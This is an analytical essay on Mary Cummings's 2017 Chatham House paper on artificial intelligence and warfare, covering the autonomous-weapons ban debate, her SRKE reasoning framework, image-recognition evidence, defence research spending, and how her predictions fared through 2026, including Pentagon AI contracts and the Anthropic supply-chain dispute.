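# Mary Cummings's "Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare" (Chatham House, 2017)

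## The autonomous weapons debate and Cummings's model of reasoning before 2017

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare* is a 16-page research paper by Mary "Missy" Cummings, an American professor of robotics. Chatham House, a London policy institute, published it in January 2017. Cummings argued that computers could not yet make the judgements needed to fire a weapon, that commercial developers of drones and driverless cars were overtaking the military, and that a ban on autonomous weapons might therefore be impractical. She based her claim about judgement on a model of reasoning she had developed earlier for engineers dividing work between people and computers.

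Cummings was a US Navy officer and pilot from 1988 to 1999 and one of the Navy's first female fighter pilots. She earned a doctorate in systems engineering in 2004, was directing the Humans and Autonomy Laboratory at Duke University when the paper appeared, and later moved to George Mason University. The paper was a draft chapter for a larger Chatham House report on AI, *Disruption Anticipated*, which Cummings, Roff, Cukier and colleagues published in June 2018.

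### The campaign for a ban

By 2017 governments and campaigners had been arguing for several years over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. In April 2013 a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots to press for a ban. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, put its size at more than 50 organisations. Governments began discussing the issue in May 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers, and experts met again in April 2015 and April 2016. In 2015 AI and robotics researchers also called for a ban in an open letter released through the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit.

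Much of the discussion came to centre on the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British organisation Article 36 had introduced in 2013. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, traced it to the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, and that a person who merely presses a fire button when a computer prompts, without understanding the situation, does not supply that control. Supporters of a ban worried in particular about an "accountability gap", in which a weapon malfunctions and strikes the wrong people, and nobody answers for it because nobody chose those targets.

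Participants in the debate had not agreed on how much human control was enough. Horowitz and Scharre proposed that operators should make a conscious decision to use a weapon, know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to judge that the attack is lawful, and be properly trained. They also proposed that the weapon should be designed and tested for effective control. Some participants took "meaningful human control" as a guide to obeying the existing laws of war. Others wanted to make it a new legal requirement, which would outlaw weapons without such control even if they could be used in compliance with those laws. Any definition also had to fit what armed forces already do. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computer processors, and Horowitz and Scharre counted that as meaningful control.

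### Two meanings of "autonomous"

Cummings used "autonomous" in a technical sense that differed from the campaigners'. In her usage, an automated system follows if-then-else rules and is deterministic, meaning that a given input always produces the same output unless something breaks. An autonomous system reasons from probabilities to estimate the best course of action from its sensor data, and it may respond differently to the same input. By this definition, even the military drones that took off, photographed a target and returned home without a pilot's help were only automated in 2017.

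The US military had adopted a different test. The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". This applies regardless of how the weapon computes its choice or whether a supervisor can call it off. A weapon that engages only targets a person has selected is semi-autonomous, even if software finds, tracks and ranks the candidates. The directive allows commanders to use supervised autonomous weapons to defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attack, but not to select people as targets. Most other lethal uses need approval from three senior officials. The department kept the definition when it revised the directive in 2023, dropping only the word "human" before "operator", as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted. In June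 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to issue another update, according to *Defining Autonomy* (2026) by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

Some old weapons meet the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. The Patriot air-defence system and the Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a radar-guided gun that shoots down incoming missiles, can engage targets on their own if their crews allow it. Neither contains AI in the modern sense, as Boyd, Conn and Trabucco point out in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence to Modern Weaponry* (2025). Israel's Harpy drone, which could find and destroy enemy radars in the early 1990s, arguably meets the definition too, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026).

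The two definitions therefore classify the same equipment differently. A Patriot battery firing by itself is an autonomous weapon to the Pentagon but, so far as it follows fixed rules, an automated system to Cummings. A drone whose image-recognition software proposes targets for a person to approve is only semi-autonomous to the Pentagon but autonomous to Cummings, because the software reasons from probabilities. Cummings did not always keep the two definitions apart. Early in the paper, she describes the common idea of an autonomous weapon as a drone that selects and engages targets without meaningful human control, which is close to the Pentagon's definition and does not involve probability.

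Cummings's own distinction between automated and autonomous systems is also less clear than it looks. Most image-recognition systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical weights that engineers set by training on examples. Once trained, such a network ordinarily gives the same picture the same scores every time, unless someone deliberately adds randomness, so it is automated by the same-input test. Yet nobody can predict from the weights how it will classify a picture unlike those in its training data. Boyd and colleagues, who draw the same contrast between deterministic software and probabilistic AI, note that errors become more likely the further an input departs from that data.

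The same-input test can also wrongly classify a system as autonomous. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, described driverless mining trucks that repeat their routes so exactly that engineers have to program in variation to keep the wheels from wearing ruts in the road. That variation makes the trucks look autonomous by the test without improving their ability to reason.

Cummings seems to have wanted predictability in use. Sensor data hardly ever repeat exactly, so a car with deterministic software may still brake on one trip down a street and not on the next, in circumstances that look identical to a passenger. Roff and Moyes treat predictability as depending on the setting as well as the technology, which is probably a better description, since the same program might be predictable over open desert but not in a town.

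### The world model

Cummings's account of how such a system reaches a decision helps explain why the setting matters. She wrote that people work through a loop of perception, cognition and action. An autonomous system runs through a similar cycle. Cameras, radar or other sensors take in the surroundings, software turns the readings into a model of those surroundings, called a world model, and further algorithms use it to choose an action. The system must keep this model up to date. If the model is inaccurate or late, the action will be wrong however good the rest of the software is.

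A drone flying from one place to another can use a simple picture of the world. Maps show preferred routes, tall obstacles and no-fly zones, radar shows which altitudes are currently clear, and satellite positioning gives the destination. There is little in the sky to hit, and the sensors are mature.

A driverless car needs similar maps, and it must also locate every nearby vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist and predict where each will be in the next few seconds. It detects them with radar, stereo cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The computer must then track them all, work out every point where their paths might cross the car's, and estimate what the traffic will do. Human drivers make such estimates with little effort, but the calculation is too large for a computer to finish in time to act safely, so it uses a best guess with some level of confidence attached. Cummings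 therefore ranked driving as much harder to automate than flying, although flying may seem more demanding to a person.

### From Rasmussen's three levels to the SRKE framework

Cummings started from Jens Rasmussen's *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983) to rank tasks by the kind of reasoning they need. Rasmussen, who worked at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, wanted to better predict how operators of industrial plants would behave in rare emergencies. He distinguished three levels of behaviour. Skill-based behaviour runs smoothly without conscious attention, as in riding a bicycle. Rule-based behaviour follows a stored procedure, which the person can usually describe. Knowledge-based behaviour is needed when the situation is unfamiliar and no rule fits. The person then has to set an explicit goal and test possible plans, often in their head, against a mental model of how the system works.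 Rasmussen gave the example of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, whose operators told Congress they had kept searching for the proper procedure when nobody had written one for what was happening.

Rasmussen's levels described people, but in her 2014 article Cummings turned them into an aid for engineers deciding which tasks to give to a computer. Earlier aids included a US committee's 1951 list of what machines do better and what people do better, and a ten-step scale, proposed by later researchers, from fully manual to fully automatic operation. Cummings found that her students understood the problem best from a chart. She placed Rasmussen's levels on it, with uncertainty as the vertical axis, and added a fourth level, expertise, at the top. The framework is called SRKE, after skill, rule, knowledge and expertise.

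Cummings uses "uncertainty" to mean that nobody can determine a situation precisely, often because information is missing or degraded. It can come from the environment, such as birds near an airport, or from inside the system, such as an erratic operator or a computer's behaviour.

Flying offers an example of each level. Holding an aircraft on its heading, altitude and airspeed is a skill. Student pilots spend most of their training learning to scan the instruments and correct any difference between the aircraft's actual and intended states. An autopilot uses equations to make the same corrections, and does it better because people struggle to sustain close attention for more than 20 to 30 minutes and their muscles lag by about half a second, while the computer responds in microseconds.

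Suppose a fire light comes on. The pilot first steadies the aircraft, which is still skill-based behaviour, and then looks up the right procedure in the manual, because there are too many to memorise. Following the checklist is rule-based behaviour. Choosing the right checklist can be harder, since one warning sound may indicate any of several faults, and faults sometimes occur together.

At the knowledge level, the checklist is no longer enough to decide what to do. In 2009, for example, US Airways Flight 1549 struck birds after take-off from New York's LaGuardia airport and lost thrust in both engines. Captain Chesley Sullenberger had to decide whether to try for a nearby airport or land on the Hudson River. He thought through the possibilities, given what he knew of the aircraft and its surroundings, and chose the river. All 155 people on board survived. In 2017 Cummings wrote that no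 autopilot of the time could have responded this way.

Cummings had told the story more fully in 2014. When an Airbus A320 loses all engine power, she explained, its flight computers automatically trim the aircraft, calculate the ideal glide speed and adjust the pitch for landing, which pilots find difficult to maintain by hand. She called this mutual support between people and computers critical to the successful landing. The 2017 paper leaves out the computers and uses the same landing as evidence that people can do things machines cannot.

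Expertise is the capacity to size up such an emergency quickly, by judgement and intuition, without comparing every possible plan. In Cummings's view, a pilot with thousands of uneventful hours is less of an expert than one who has dealt with many failures over the same period. She cites Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice caused its airspeed sensors to give false readings and the crew lacked the knowledge or expertise to cope. In the 2017 paper, she gives weapons release as her example of a time-critical setting for expert judgement. The border between the top two levels is hard to find, because Sullenberger also had to judge his situation in very little time, yet Cummings classifies his decision as knowledge.

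### Why the lower levels are easier to automate

In skill-based tasks, error can be measured directly. If an aircraft sinks below its assigned altitude, instruments register the difference, the computer corrects it, and the loop repeats. Rules already have the if-then-else form of a conventional program, but the computer must still pick the right one, and the set of rules may be incomplete. At the higher levels of reasoning, the situation is ambiguous and nobody can define the best answer mathematically. Algorithms there suffer from what Cummings calls brittleness. They consider only the variables that designers identified in advance, and may fail on cases that differ even slightly from the expected ones.

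A task's level does not by itself determine whether it can be automated, because automation also depends on reliable sensors. In 2014 cars could park themselves, but the limits of computer vision made it extremely difficult for a driverless car to follow a traffic officer's gestures. Even the most advanced surgical robots remained under a surgeon's direct remote control, because their sensors could not reliably close the feedback loop.

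Cummings's use of Rasmussen's account of skill also has a weakness. She quotes him on movement as a response to an "error signal" and remarks that control engineers learn exactly this. But Rasmussen introduced that kind of feedback as an exception, which people use rarely and only for slow, accurate movements such as drawing. In his account, rapid skilled movement leaves no time for direct correction and depends on a flexible internal model of the world. Autopilots work well regardless, so her example holds. The general claim that skills are the easiest tasks to automate is less secure, because much human skill may not rely on the kind of feedback loop an autopilot uses.

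The framework's larger gap is its lack of any measurement. Its uncertainty axis has no units, and it includes no test for deciding when a machine has reached a given level. Cummings described the levels as a continuum without clear thresholds, and Rasmussen had already called the boundary between skill and rule "not quite distinct", because it shifts with a person's training and attention. This hardly matters for teaching engineers. Cummings (2018), in *Informing Autonomous System Design*, again presented the framework as a way to help people from various technical backgrounds think about how work is divided between humans and machines.

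The lack of a fixed scale for uncertainty matters more when forecasting what machines cannot do, because any task a machine masters can then be reclassified as less uncertain. In 2014, after computers had beaten human champions at chess and the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, Cummings described both chess and the work of IBM's question-answering computer Watson as cases of low uncertainty. Her classification may well be right, but without a scale fixed beforehand it explains the victories only after the fact. A proper test would set the conditions in advance and compare the errors of people and machines as the cases grow less familiar. Cummings later moved towards such a comparison for weapons with her proposal for "meaningful human certification".

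## January 2017: the paper's argument and its evidence

Cummings ranked tasks by the reasoning they need, then applied the ranking to the decision to release a weapon. She thought a machine could make this decision only if it could resolve an ambiguous situation well enough to reach an acceptable outcome. An autonomous drone could probably hit a static target on a military installation, since many countries already had missiles that did this. A drone sent to kill a particular person would have to work out from live imagery that it had found the right person and that its weapon would kill nobody else. She wrote that no drone could do this in January 2017 and that the ability was still several years away.

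The two missions differ mainly in who does the difficult reasoning and when. A static target is fixed and mapped, and people have identified it and judged the attack acceptable in advance. The machine only has to navigate, which belongs to the lower levels of the SRKE framework. A dynamic target moves or appears during the operation, so the machine has to identify it and judge whether an attack is acceptable. Calling the static mission feasible therefore concedes less about autonomous weapons than it seems to. A missile flying to a place that a person picked is not an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition. The static mission still involves uncertainty, because civilians may arrive at the site after launch.

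Cummings attributed the machines' weakness to their difficulty with induction, the drawing of general rules from particular cases, which people use for both moral and visual judgement. She wrote that people had to tune machine learning and interpret the patterns it detected, and argued that its brittleness made it less useful as uncertainty grew. She accepted that people also guess from incomplete information. But a weapon's error may kill the wrong person, whereas a thermostat that mispredicts when its owner will come home does little harm.

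Finding one particular person is hard partly because even a low error rate can make most matches wrong. If a program wrongly matches one passer-by in a thousand to the target's face and scans 10,000 people, it will flag about ten innocent people and at most one target. Cummings put the point more loosely, calling it "multiple orders of magnitude more difficult" to identify a specific truck carrying specific people than to tell a car from a bicycle at close range. She gave no measurement to support this, and no figure for how often human operators pick the wrong target.

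Her argument also combines two problems that need different solutions. Better sensors and software might one day identify a person reliably, but they would not settle how much risk to bystanders is acceptable. Her evidence concerns only identification.

### The image-recognition figures

That evidence consists of two results from ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs labelled with the objects they contain. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011) described an algorithm that named the object correctly 15.8 per cent of the time when choosing among some 22,000 categories. Cummings wrote that other algorithms reached 60–70 per cent with only 1,000 categories, citing *OverFeat* (Sermanet, Eigen and colleagues, 2013). Both figures are accurate. *OverFeat* reported about 61 to 66 per cent for different versions of its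 program. The best result before the 15.8 per cent was 9.3 per cent, and random guessing would score less than 0.005 per cent.

Cummings wrongly wrote that both studies needed 10 million labelled images. Le and colleagues used 10 million unlabelled images, one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos, to test whether a neural network could learn to detect faces without being told which pictures contained one. The network did learn this to a degree. Its best single unit separated faces from other pictures with 81.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 64.8 per cent for answering "no face" every time.

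For the 22,000-category test, Le and colleagues then trained the network on about half of ImageNet's 14 million labelled pictures. Without the earlier unlabelled stage, the network still reached 13.6 per cent accuracy, so most of its accuracy came from training on the labelled pictures. Sermanet and colleagues used 1.2 million labelled images.

The mistake barely weakens Cummings's point that people learn from far fewer examples. Seven million pictures across 22,000 categories is still more than 300 per category, and 1.2 million across 1,000 is 1,200. But it hides a result that counts against her claim that these tools only found patterns "significantly tuned by humans", since the network learned to detect faces without being given images labelled as faces. Another result from the same experiments supports her, because it shows that the network depended heavily on what its data happened to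 contain. When Le and colleagues removed the training images in which separate software found a face, accuracy fell to 72.5 per cent, about what a simple filter achieved.

A bigger problem is that both results were old by January 2017. On the 1,000-category task, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, got the first guess right 80.6 per cent of the time. Researchers often allow five guesses, because a photograph may show several objects but carry a label for only one. Sermanet and colleagues had an error rate of 13 to 17 per cent by that measure, and He and colleagues reached 3.57 per cent by combining six networks. *Deep Image* (2015) puts the human error rate at 5.1 per cent, which the network in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) had already beaten with 4.94 per cent.

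Results on the 22,000 categories had also improved. Microsoft's system Adam roughly doubled the earlier record with a thirtieth of the machines, according to *Project Adam*. The Register's *Microsoft's new 'Adam' AI trounces Google ... and beats HUMANS* (2014) gave its accuracy as 29.8 per cent, which remained the record until August 2017, when *PowerAI DDL* (2017) reported 33.8 per cent.

The Register also put a typical human's score on this test at around 20 per cent, whereas Cummings had written that people can accurately name far more than 22,000 objects. A news report is weak evidence for that figure, but the figure is plausible because many of the categories are narrow. Even the 1,000-category version includes the coucal, a bird that few people could name.

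Newer figures would have weakened her contrast between people and machines, but they would not have shown that a drone could choose its own targets. As Sermanet and colleagues explain, most pictures in the classification test contain one roughly centred object that fills much of the frame. A drone's camera may show many small objects, some of them partly hidden. Detection is the closer test, because a program must find every object and mark its position, and it loses points for false alarms. On COCO, another collection of photographs, He and colleagues' basic detector scored only 48.4 per cent when its boxes had to overlap the objects by at least half, and 27.2 per cent on the stricter standard measure. These scores would have supported Cummings's argument better than the figures she chose.

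An average error rate can also hide failures that would matter in a weapon. Even with five guesses per image, which a weapon does not get, the program in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* missed 49 per cent of letter openers, though it made no errors in 113 other categories.

By 2026 researchers were classifying images with general-purpose models that handle both text and pictures, as in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026). ImageNet's labels had also become a research problem, the subject of *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026).

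### Research spending

Cummings next considered who was likely to develop the missing abilities, and argued that commercial companies were leaving military developers behind. Her main example was driverless cars, which grew out of a programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran from 2004 to 2007. When it ended, the cars could move only slowly around closed courses and still had accidents. A decade later, she wrote, industry was on the verge of selling driverless cars around the world, while military vehicles had made very little progress.

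Cummings attributed the difference largely to money. In 2014–16, the aerospace and defence sector spent only about 15 per cent as much on research and development worldwide as the information and communication sector, and a third as much as the automotive sector.

Cummings did not break these totals down by technology, so they do not show how much anyone spent on autonomy. She took them from a joint forecast by *R&D Magazine* and the Industrial Research Institute, an association of companies. The institute announced the forecast on 5 January 2016 in *IRI Partners with R&D Magazine for 2016 Global Funding Forecast* (2016), so the figures for that year were projections.

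An earlier edition, Battelle and *R&D Magazine*'s *2014 Global R&D Funding Forecast* (2013), indicates what such totals contain. The information and communication sector covers computer chips, telecommunications, tablets and gaming, and two-thirds of the companies surveyed in it named cloud computing as a key area of development. In aerospace, Boeing typically spent more than 60 per cent of its research budget on commercial airliners.

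The same survey casts some doubt on Cummings's statement that autonomous systems were not a priority for the US defence industry. Seventy per cent of respondents from aerospace, defence and security companies named autonomous vehicles as a key area for the next three years, up from 57 per cent two years earlier. Companies can name an area without spending money on it, though, so she may still have been right about budgets.

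Government money is a more serious omission. For aerospace and defence, Battelle and *R&D Magazine* counted only what companies paid for themselves and left out research under defence contracts. If the 2016 edition kept this method, as seems likely, Cummings's comparison excludes the money a government spends when it hires a company to develop a weapon. A survey of US businesses that Wolfe reported for the National Science Foundation gives both kinds of figure for 2016:

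| Industry (US, 2016) | Research paid for by the companies themselves | Research from all sources of funding |
|---|---|---|
| Aerospace | $12.3 billion | $26.6 billion |
| Cars and parts | $19.3 billion | $22.0 billion |
| Software publishers | $33.1 billion | $33.5 billion |
| Computer and electronic products | $68.5 billion | $77.4 billion |

When government money is included, US aerospace companies did more research than carmakers. Software and electronics companies led with or without that money. The automotive comparison is therefore a poor guide to American military research, although figures from one country do not refute a worldwide ratio.

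The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Domestic R&D paid for by the U.S. federal government* attributes $8.1 billion of research on aircraft, engines and parts to the Department of Defense, and $3.2 billion of aerospace research to NASA, a civilian agency. The Department of Defense paid another $3.0 billion to makers of search, detection and navigation instruments, which the survey classes as computer and electronic products rather than aerospace. A comparison by industry can therefore count research on military sensors, which any autonomous weapon would need, as commercial.

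### Engineers and institutional resistance

Cummings thought money mattered chiefly because it attracts people. Autonomous systems need engineers who understand both hardware and software, and few universities were training them. In 2013 Google bought Boston Dynamics, once the leading US company in military robotics research, to develop robots for domestic use. In 2015, she wrote, Uber hired 40 roboticists from Carnegie Mellon University's National Robotics Engineering Center. In 2016 General Motors paid more than $1 billion for Cruise Automation, a driverless-car start-up.

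These cases are good evidence that commercial companies badly wanted roboticists, but weak evidence that defence companies were losing them. Uber's recruits came from a university, and the price of Cruise presumably covered its technology and prospects as well as its staff. Only Boston Dynamics had been a military developer. Cummings did not count the engineers who had left defence companies or compare their pay with what commercial companies offered.

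Her examples of institutional resistance suggest that military progress was also slow because the armed forces preferred aircraft with pilots. The US Navy had intended the X-47 to be an autonomous fighter and bomber, but according to Cummings, after many successful sea trials it planned to use the aircraft as a refuelling tanker instead. She called the original purpose achievable, and if it was, a shortage of engineers does not explain the decision. It is also hard to see how an autonomous bomber was achievable when machines could not yet judge whether to fire. She may have had in mind an aircraft that attacks static targets or waits for a person's approval.

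The Air Force was considering whether to restart production of the F-22 fighter rather than buy more drones. Cummings compared the F-22's operating cost of $68,362 an hour with the Predator drone's $3,679, a nearly nineteenfold difference. She wrote that the Predator could perform most of the F-22's core functions but not air-to-air combat, which the F-22 had also been unable to perform previously because of technical problems.

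But the F-22 is a supersonic stealth fighter designed mainly for air-to-air combat, while the Predator was a slow, propeller-driven aircraft with little chance of surviving against a capable air force, so an hour of flying one is not equivalent to an hour of flying the other. Crews on the ground flew the Predator by remote control, so its low cost may be an argument for buying drones, but it is not evidence for autonomy. Cummings's broader claim, that many officers accepted drones only in supporting roles, fits the X-47's history better. To support the claim of in-fighting over drones, she cited a 2012 article she had co-written.

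### The objection to a ban

Cummings had doubts about a ban but did not reject it outright. She found the calls for one understandable given what machines could not do, but thought the technology's civilian uses made a ban difficult to write and perhaps impractical. A ban might cover too much, because the software that guides a missile from a drone would probably resemble the software that guides a parcel. It might also be ineffective, because derivative or even superior technology could be on sale commercially.

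Cummings also asked whether "weapon" meant the missile or the drone carrying it. If it means the missile, a ban would cover missiles that pick their own targets after launch, but the drone could still fly and search by itself. If it means the drone, the ban might cover navigation software that civilian aircraft also use.

Defining the weapon by what the whole system does, as the Pentagon does, avoids much of this difficulty. A parcel drone falls outside that definition because it does not engage targets, however well it navigates. Governments have also banned a military use of a common technology before. A protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons prohibits lasers designed to blind people, and other lasers remain on sale.

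The worry that a ban would achieve too little is harder to answer. An inspector can examine a blinding laser, but a drone that proposes a target may differ from one that attacks it by only a small change in software. Cummings made a related point, that the autonomy of commercial drones was becoming difficult to tell from that of military ones, but she did not discuss inspection. Still, even if some people could evade a ban by using commercial parts, it might keep autonomous weapons out of the arsenals of states that obeyed it.

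She considered poorly tested systems a more immediate problem. Defence companies short of money and expertise might field systems without adequate safeguards, including semi-autonomous ones that a ban would not cover. Armed forces might lease critical AI services, such as image analysis, from Google, Amazon or Facebook. She also worried about companies and countries that rushed products to market. Familiarity with driverless cars and delivery drones might make the public and the military more willing to accept autonomous systems, and so encourage governments to pay for them.

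Cummings inferred this danger from the spending and hiring figures and gave no example of a military system that had failed because its developers lacked expertise. The inference was reasonable, and it does not depend on the exact ratios, since a well-funded company can also test badly. But the danger is not really an argument against a ban, because a government could support a ban and also demand better testing of the systems that remained legal.

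Cummings's paper appeared on 26 January 2017. About two weeks later, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a US magazine about threats from technology, recommended it to readers in a short article, *Who will have the AI edge?* (Ivers, 2017). Ivers presented the paper as being about competition between companies and armed forces, repeated the spending comparison without questioning it, and did not mention the proposed ban. Ivers picked out two of Cummings's worries: that governments would come to depend on private companies for their knowledge of AI, and that autonomous systems would enter service without the testing that militaries usually insist on. Ivers wrote that it was "anybody's guess" whether either would make Washington take AI more seriously.

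## How the paper's predictions turned out, 2018 to 2026

Chatham House republished Cummings's paper on 14 June 2018 as a chapter of *Artificial Intelligence and International Affairs*, the larger report by Cummings, Roff and colleagues for which she had drafted it. The text is nearly the same, including the predictions and the image-recognition figures. Cummings updated a few facts, such as the ownership of Boston Dynamics, which Google's parent company had agreed in 2017 to sell to a subsidiary of Japan's SoftBank.

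Her main addition is about the first pedestrian killed by an autonomously operated vehicle, a woman struck in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 by a Volvo that Uber was testing in self-driving mode. Cummings cited the death as evidence that computer vision was far from perfect, and wrote that the car had failed to detect the woman in "reportedly near-ideal conditions". But the US National Transportation Safety Board had already reported in May 2018 that the car's sensors registered her about six seconds before the impact, and that its software classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. The car detected her but misclassified her, which fits Cummings's account of brittleness better than her own version of the crash does.

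The 2018 text also leaves out, without explanation, a sentence saying that Google had long avoided military contracts. By then this was no longer true, because Google had been working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017 to analyse drone video with AI. Thousands of its employees protested, and at the start of June 2018, two weeks before the chapter appeared, Google announced that it would not renew the contract.

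### Leasing AI from commercial companies

Cummings asked in 2017 whether armed forces would end up leasing critical AI services, such as image analysis, from Google, Amazon or Facebook. Maven was such a service, and it continued after Google withdrew. The software company Palantir now supplies Maven's targeting platform, the Maven Smart System. Google lifted its ban on AI for weapons in 2025, as Steckler (2026) recounts in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank.

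In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting", according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), which draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. Tools based on these prototypes now run on classified networks. The arrangement goes further than the leasing Cummings described, because the Pentagon also expects the companies to help shape how it uses their technology.

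The Pentagon then fell out with Anthropic over the company's terms of use, which prohibited using its model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, and on 26 February Anthropic refused, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog's summary of a later court opinion. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk. Three days later the department's chief information officer set a 180-day limit for removing Anthropic's products.

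The department had relied on two different laws, and the courts have disagreed. In August a federal judge in California called the designation "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority held that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge argued that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not such a risk under the law. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. The court had not ruled on that request by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in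 *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case.

Meanwhile the Pentagon had found other suppliers. On 1 May it announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on its classified networks. Senator Warren's office lists them in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026): OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Oracle, the chipmaker Nvidia, Reflection, and SpaceX, which has absorbed xAI. Two of the three companies Cummings named are on the list.

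Cummings also warned that buying AI off the shelf would affect military readiness, and the evidence on this is mixed. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 10 September that about 90 per cent of classified work had moved off Anthropic's models, so the department could replace a major supplier in roughly six months. Michael called the change "great", though he was not a neutral judge. He also told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Having several suppliers protects the Pentagon from any one company's terms or technical decline, but the Pentagon still depends on the AI industry.

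Buying commercial AI has not closed the gap with civilian users either. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems, because the Pentagon's own AI portal did not let staff build agents or connect the AI to their email. The portal already offered Google's Gemini, and Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, reported two more commercial models arriving on 31 August. The official's estimate is one person's, but it suggests that the department's limits on how staff use these models contribute to the gap, a cause that Cummings did not stress.

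Cummings feared that the best engineers would prefer commercial employers. Her argument has held up in an unexpected way, because those employers now work for the military and some engineers object to the work itself. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that research engineer Sofia Liguori left Google DeepMind over its current military contracts, and Steckler mentions resignations at OpenAI too.

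### Driverless vehicles for civilians and soldiers

Cummings expected the average American to have a driverless vehicle before soldiers on the battlefield did. Civilians have come first, at least as passengers. By the end of 2025 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, was giving several hundred thousand paid driverless rides a week in American cities. The average American still does not have a driverless vehicle, and even these rides took much longer to arrive than Cummings implied when she wrote that industry was "on the verge" of selling driverless cars around the world. Steckler notes that Waymo and Tesla keep their autonomous vehicles to validated roads, and that the vehicles still have trouble with some weather, complex terrain and unexpected obstacles. Waymo employs people in the United States and the Philippines to advise its cars remotely in difficult situations.

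Unmanned ground vehicles play a central part in the war in Ukraine, along with aerial and naval drones, but Steckler describes the vast majority of these machines as far from autonomous. A supply robot that a soldier steers by radio is not a driverless vehicle in Cummings's sense, so her ordering looks right.

Her explanation for the military's slow progress is less convincing. She attributed it largely to money and the engineers it attracts. Steckler points to data and surroundings instead. Waymo's latest dataset covers more than 500,000 hours of driving in the places where its cars will operate, and nobody has anything similar for an unfamiliar battlefield. An enemy will also try to fool the sensors. US Marines once got past an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. An army with Waymo's budget would still face these problems, which one could have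 predicted from Cummings's own SRKE framework because it ranks tasks by uncertainty.

### Cheap drones and small companies

Cummings thought small companies were unlikely to build drones that could compete with the Predator, but thought they would compete in surveillance and communication. She also warned that terrorists might go online and buy drones as capable as the military's, and noted that footage of armed drones was already common on YouTube.

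Cummings was right that cheap drones would spread, but she underestimated what they would do. Russia and Ukraine each produce millions of unmanned systems a year, and Ukraine deploys about 9,000 drones a day. Most are first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through a camera, and most of Ukraine's expendable drones cost less than $1,000. They have not matched the Predator's range or endurance, but armies use so many of them that they compete with expensive aircraft and artillery as a way to destroy targets. Cummings had not expected small manufacturers to produce drones that could do this.

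An American company, SpektreWorks, comes closer to contradicting her. It has possibly as few as 15 employees, and in summer 2025 it won a $30 million contract for LUCAS, an attack drone it had copied from Iran's Shahed. Less than a year later, US forces were flying LUCAS in combat against Iran. But LUCAS is much simpler than a Predator, and Steckler cautions that nobody yet knows how many the company can make. Anduril, a newer defence company, is building an unmanned wingman for fighter jets, which is far more advanced than the Predator. However, Anduril has billions of dollars in backing and is no longer the kind of small company she had in mind.

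Commercial manufacturing mattered more to this spread than commercial autonomy. Chinese companies supply over 80 per cent of the world's commercial drones, and both sides in Ukraine rely on cheap Chinese parts. A Ukrainian company and its British partner beat every American entrant in the first round of the Pentagon's Drone Dominance competition, which is for contracts worth more than $1 billion. Their drone trails a fibre-optic cable back to its pilot, so it can withstand radio jamming without being autonomous.

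### Who chooses the target

In January 2017 and again in June 2018, Cummings wrote that letting a drone decide whether a target met the criteria for attack was "still several years away". Reports of "AI drones" since then describe three uses of software, only one of which would be evidence against her prediction.

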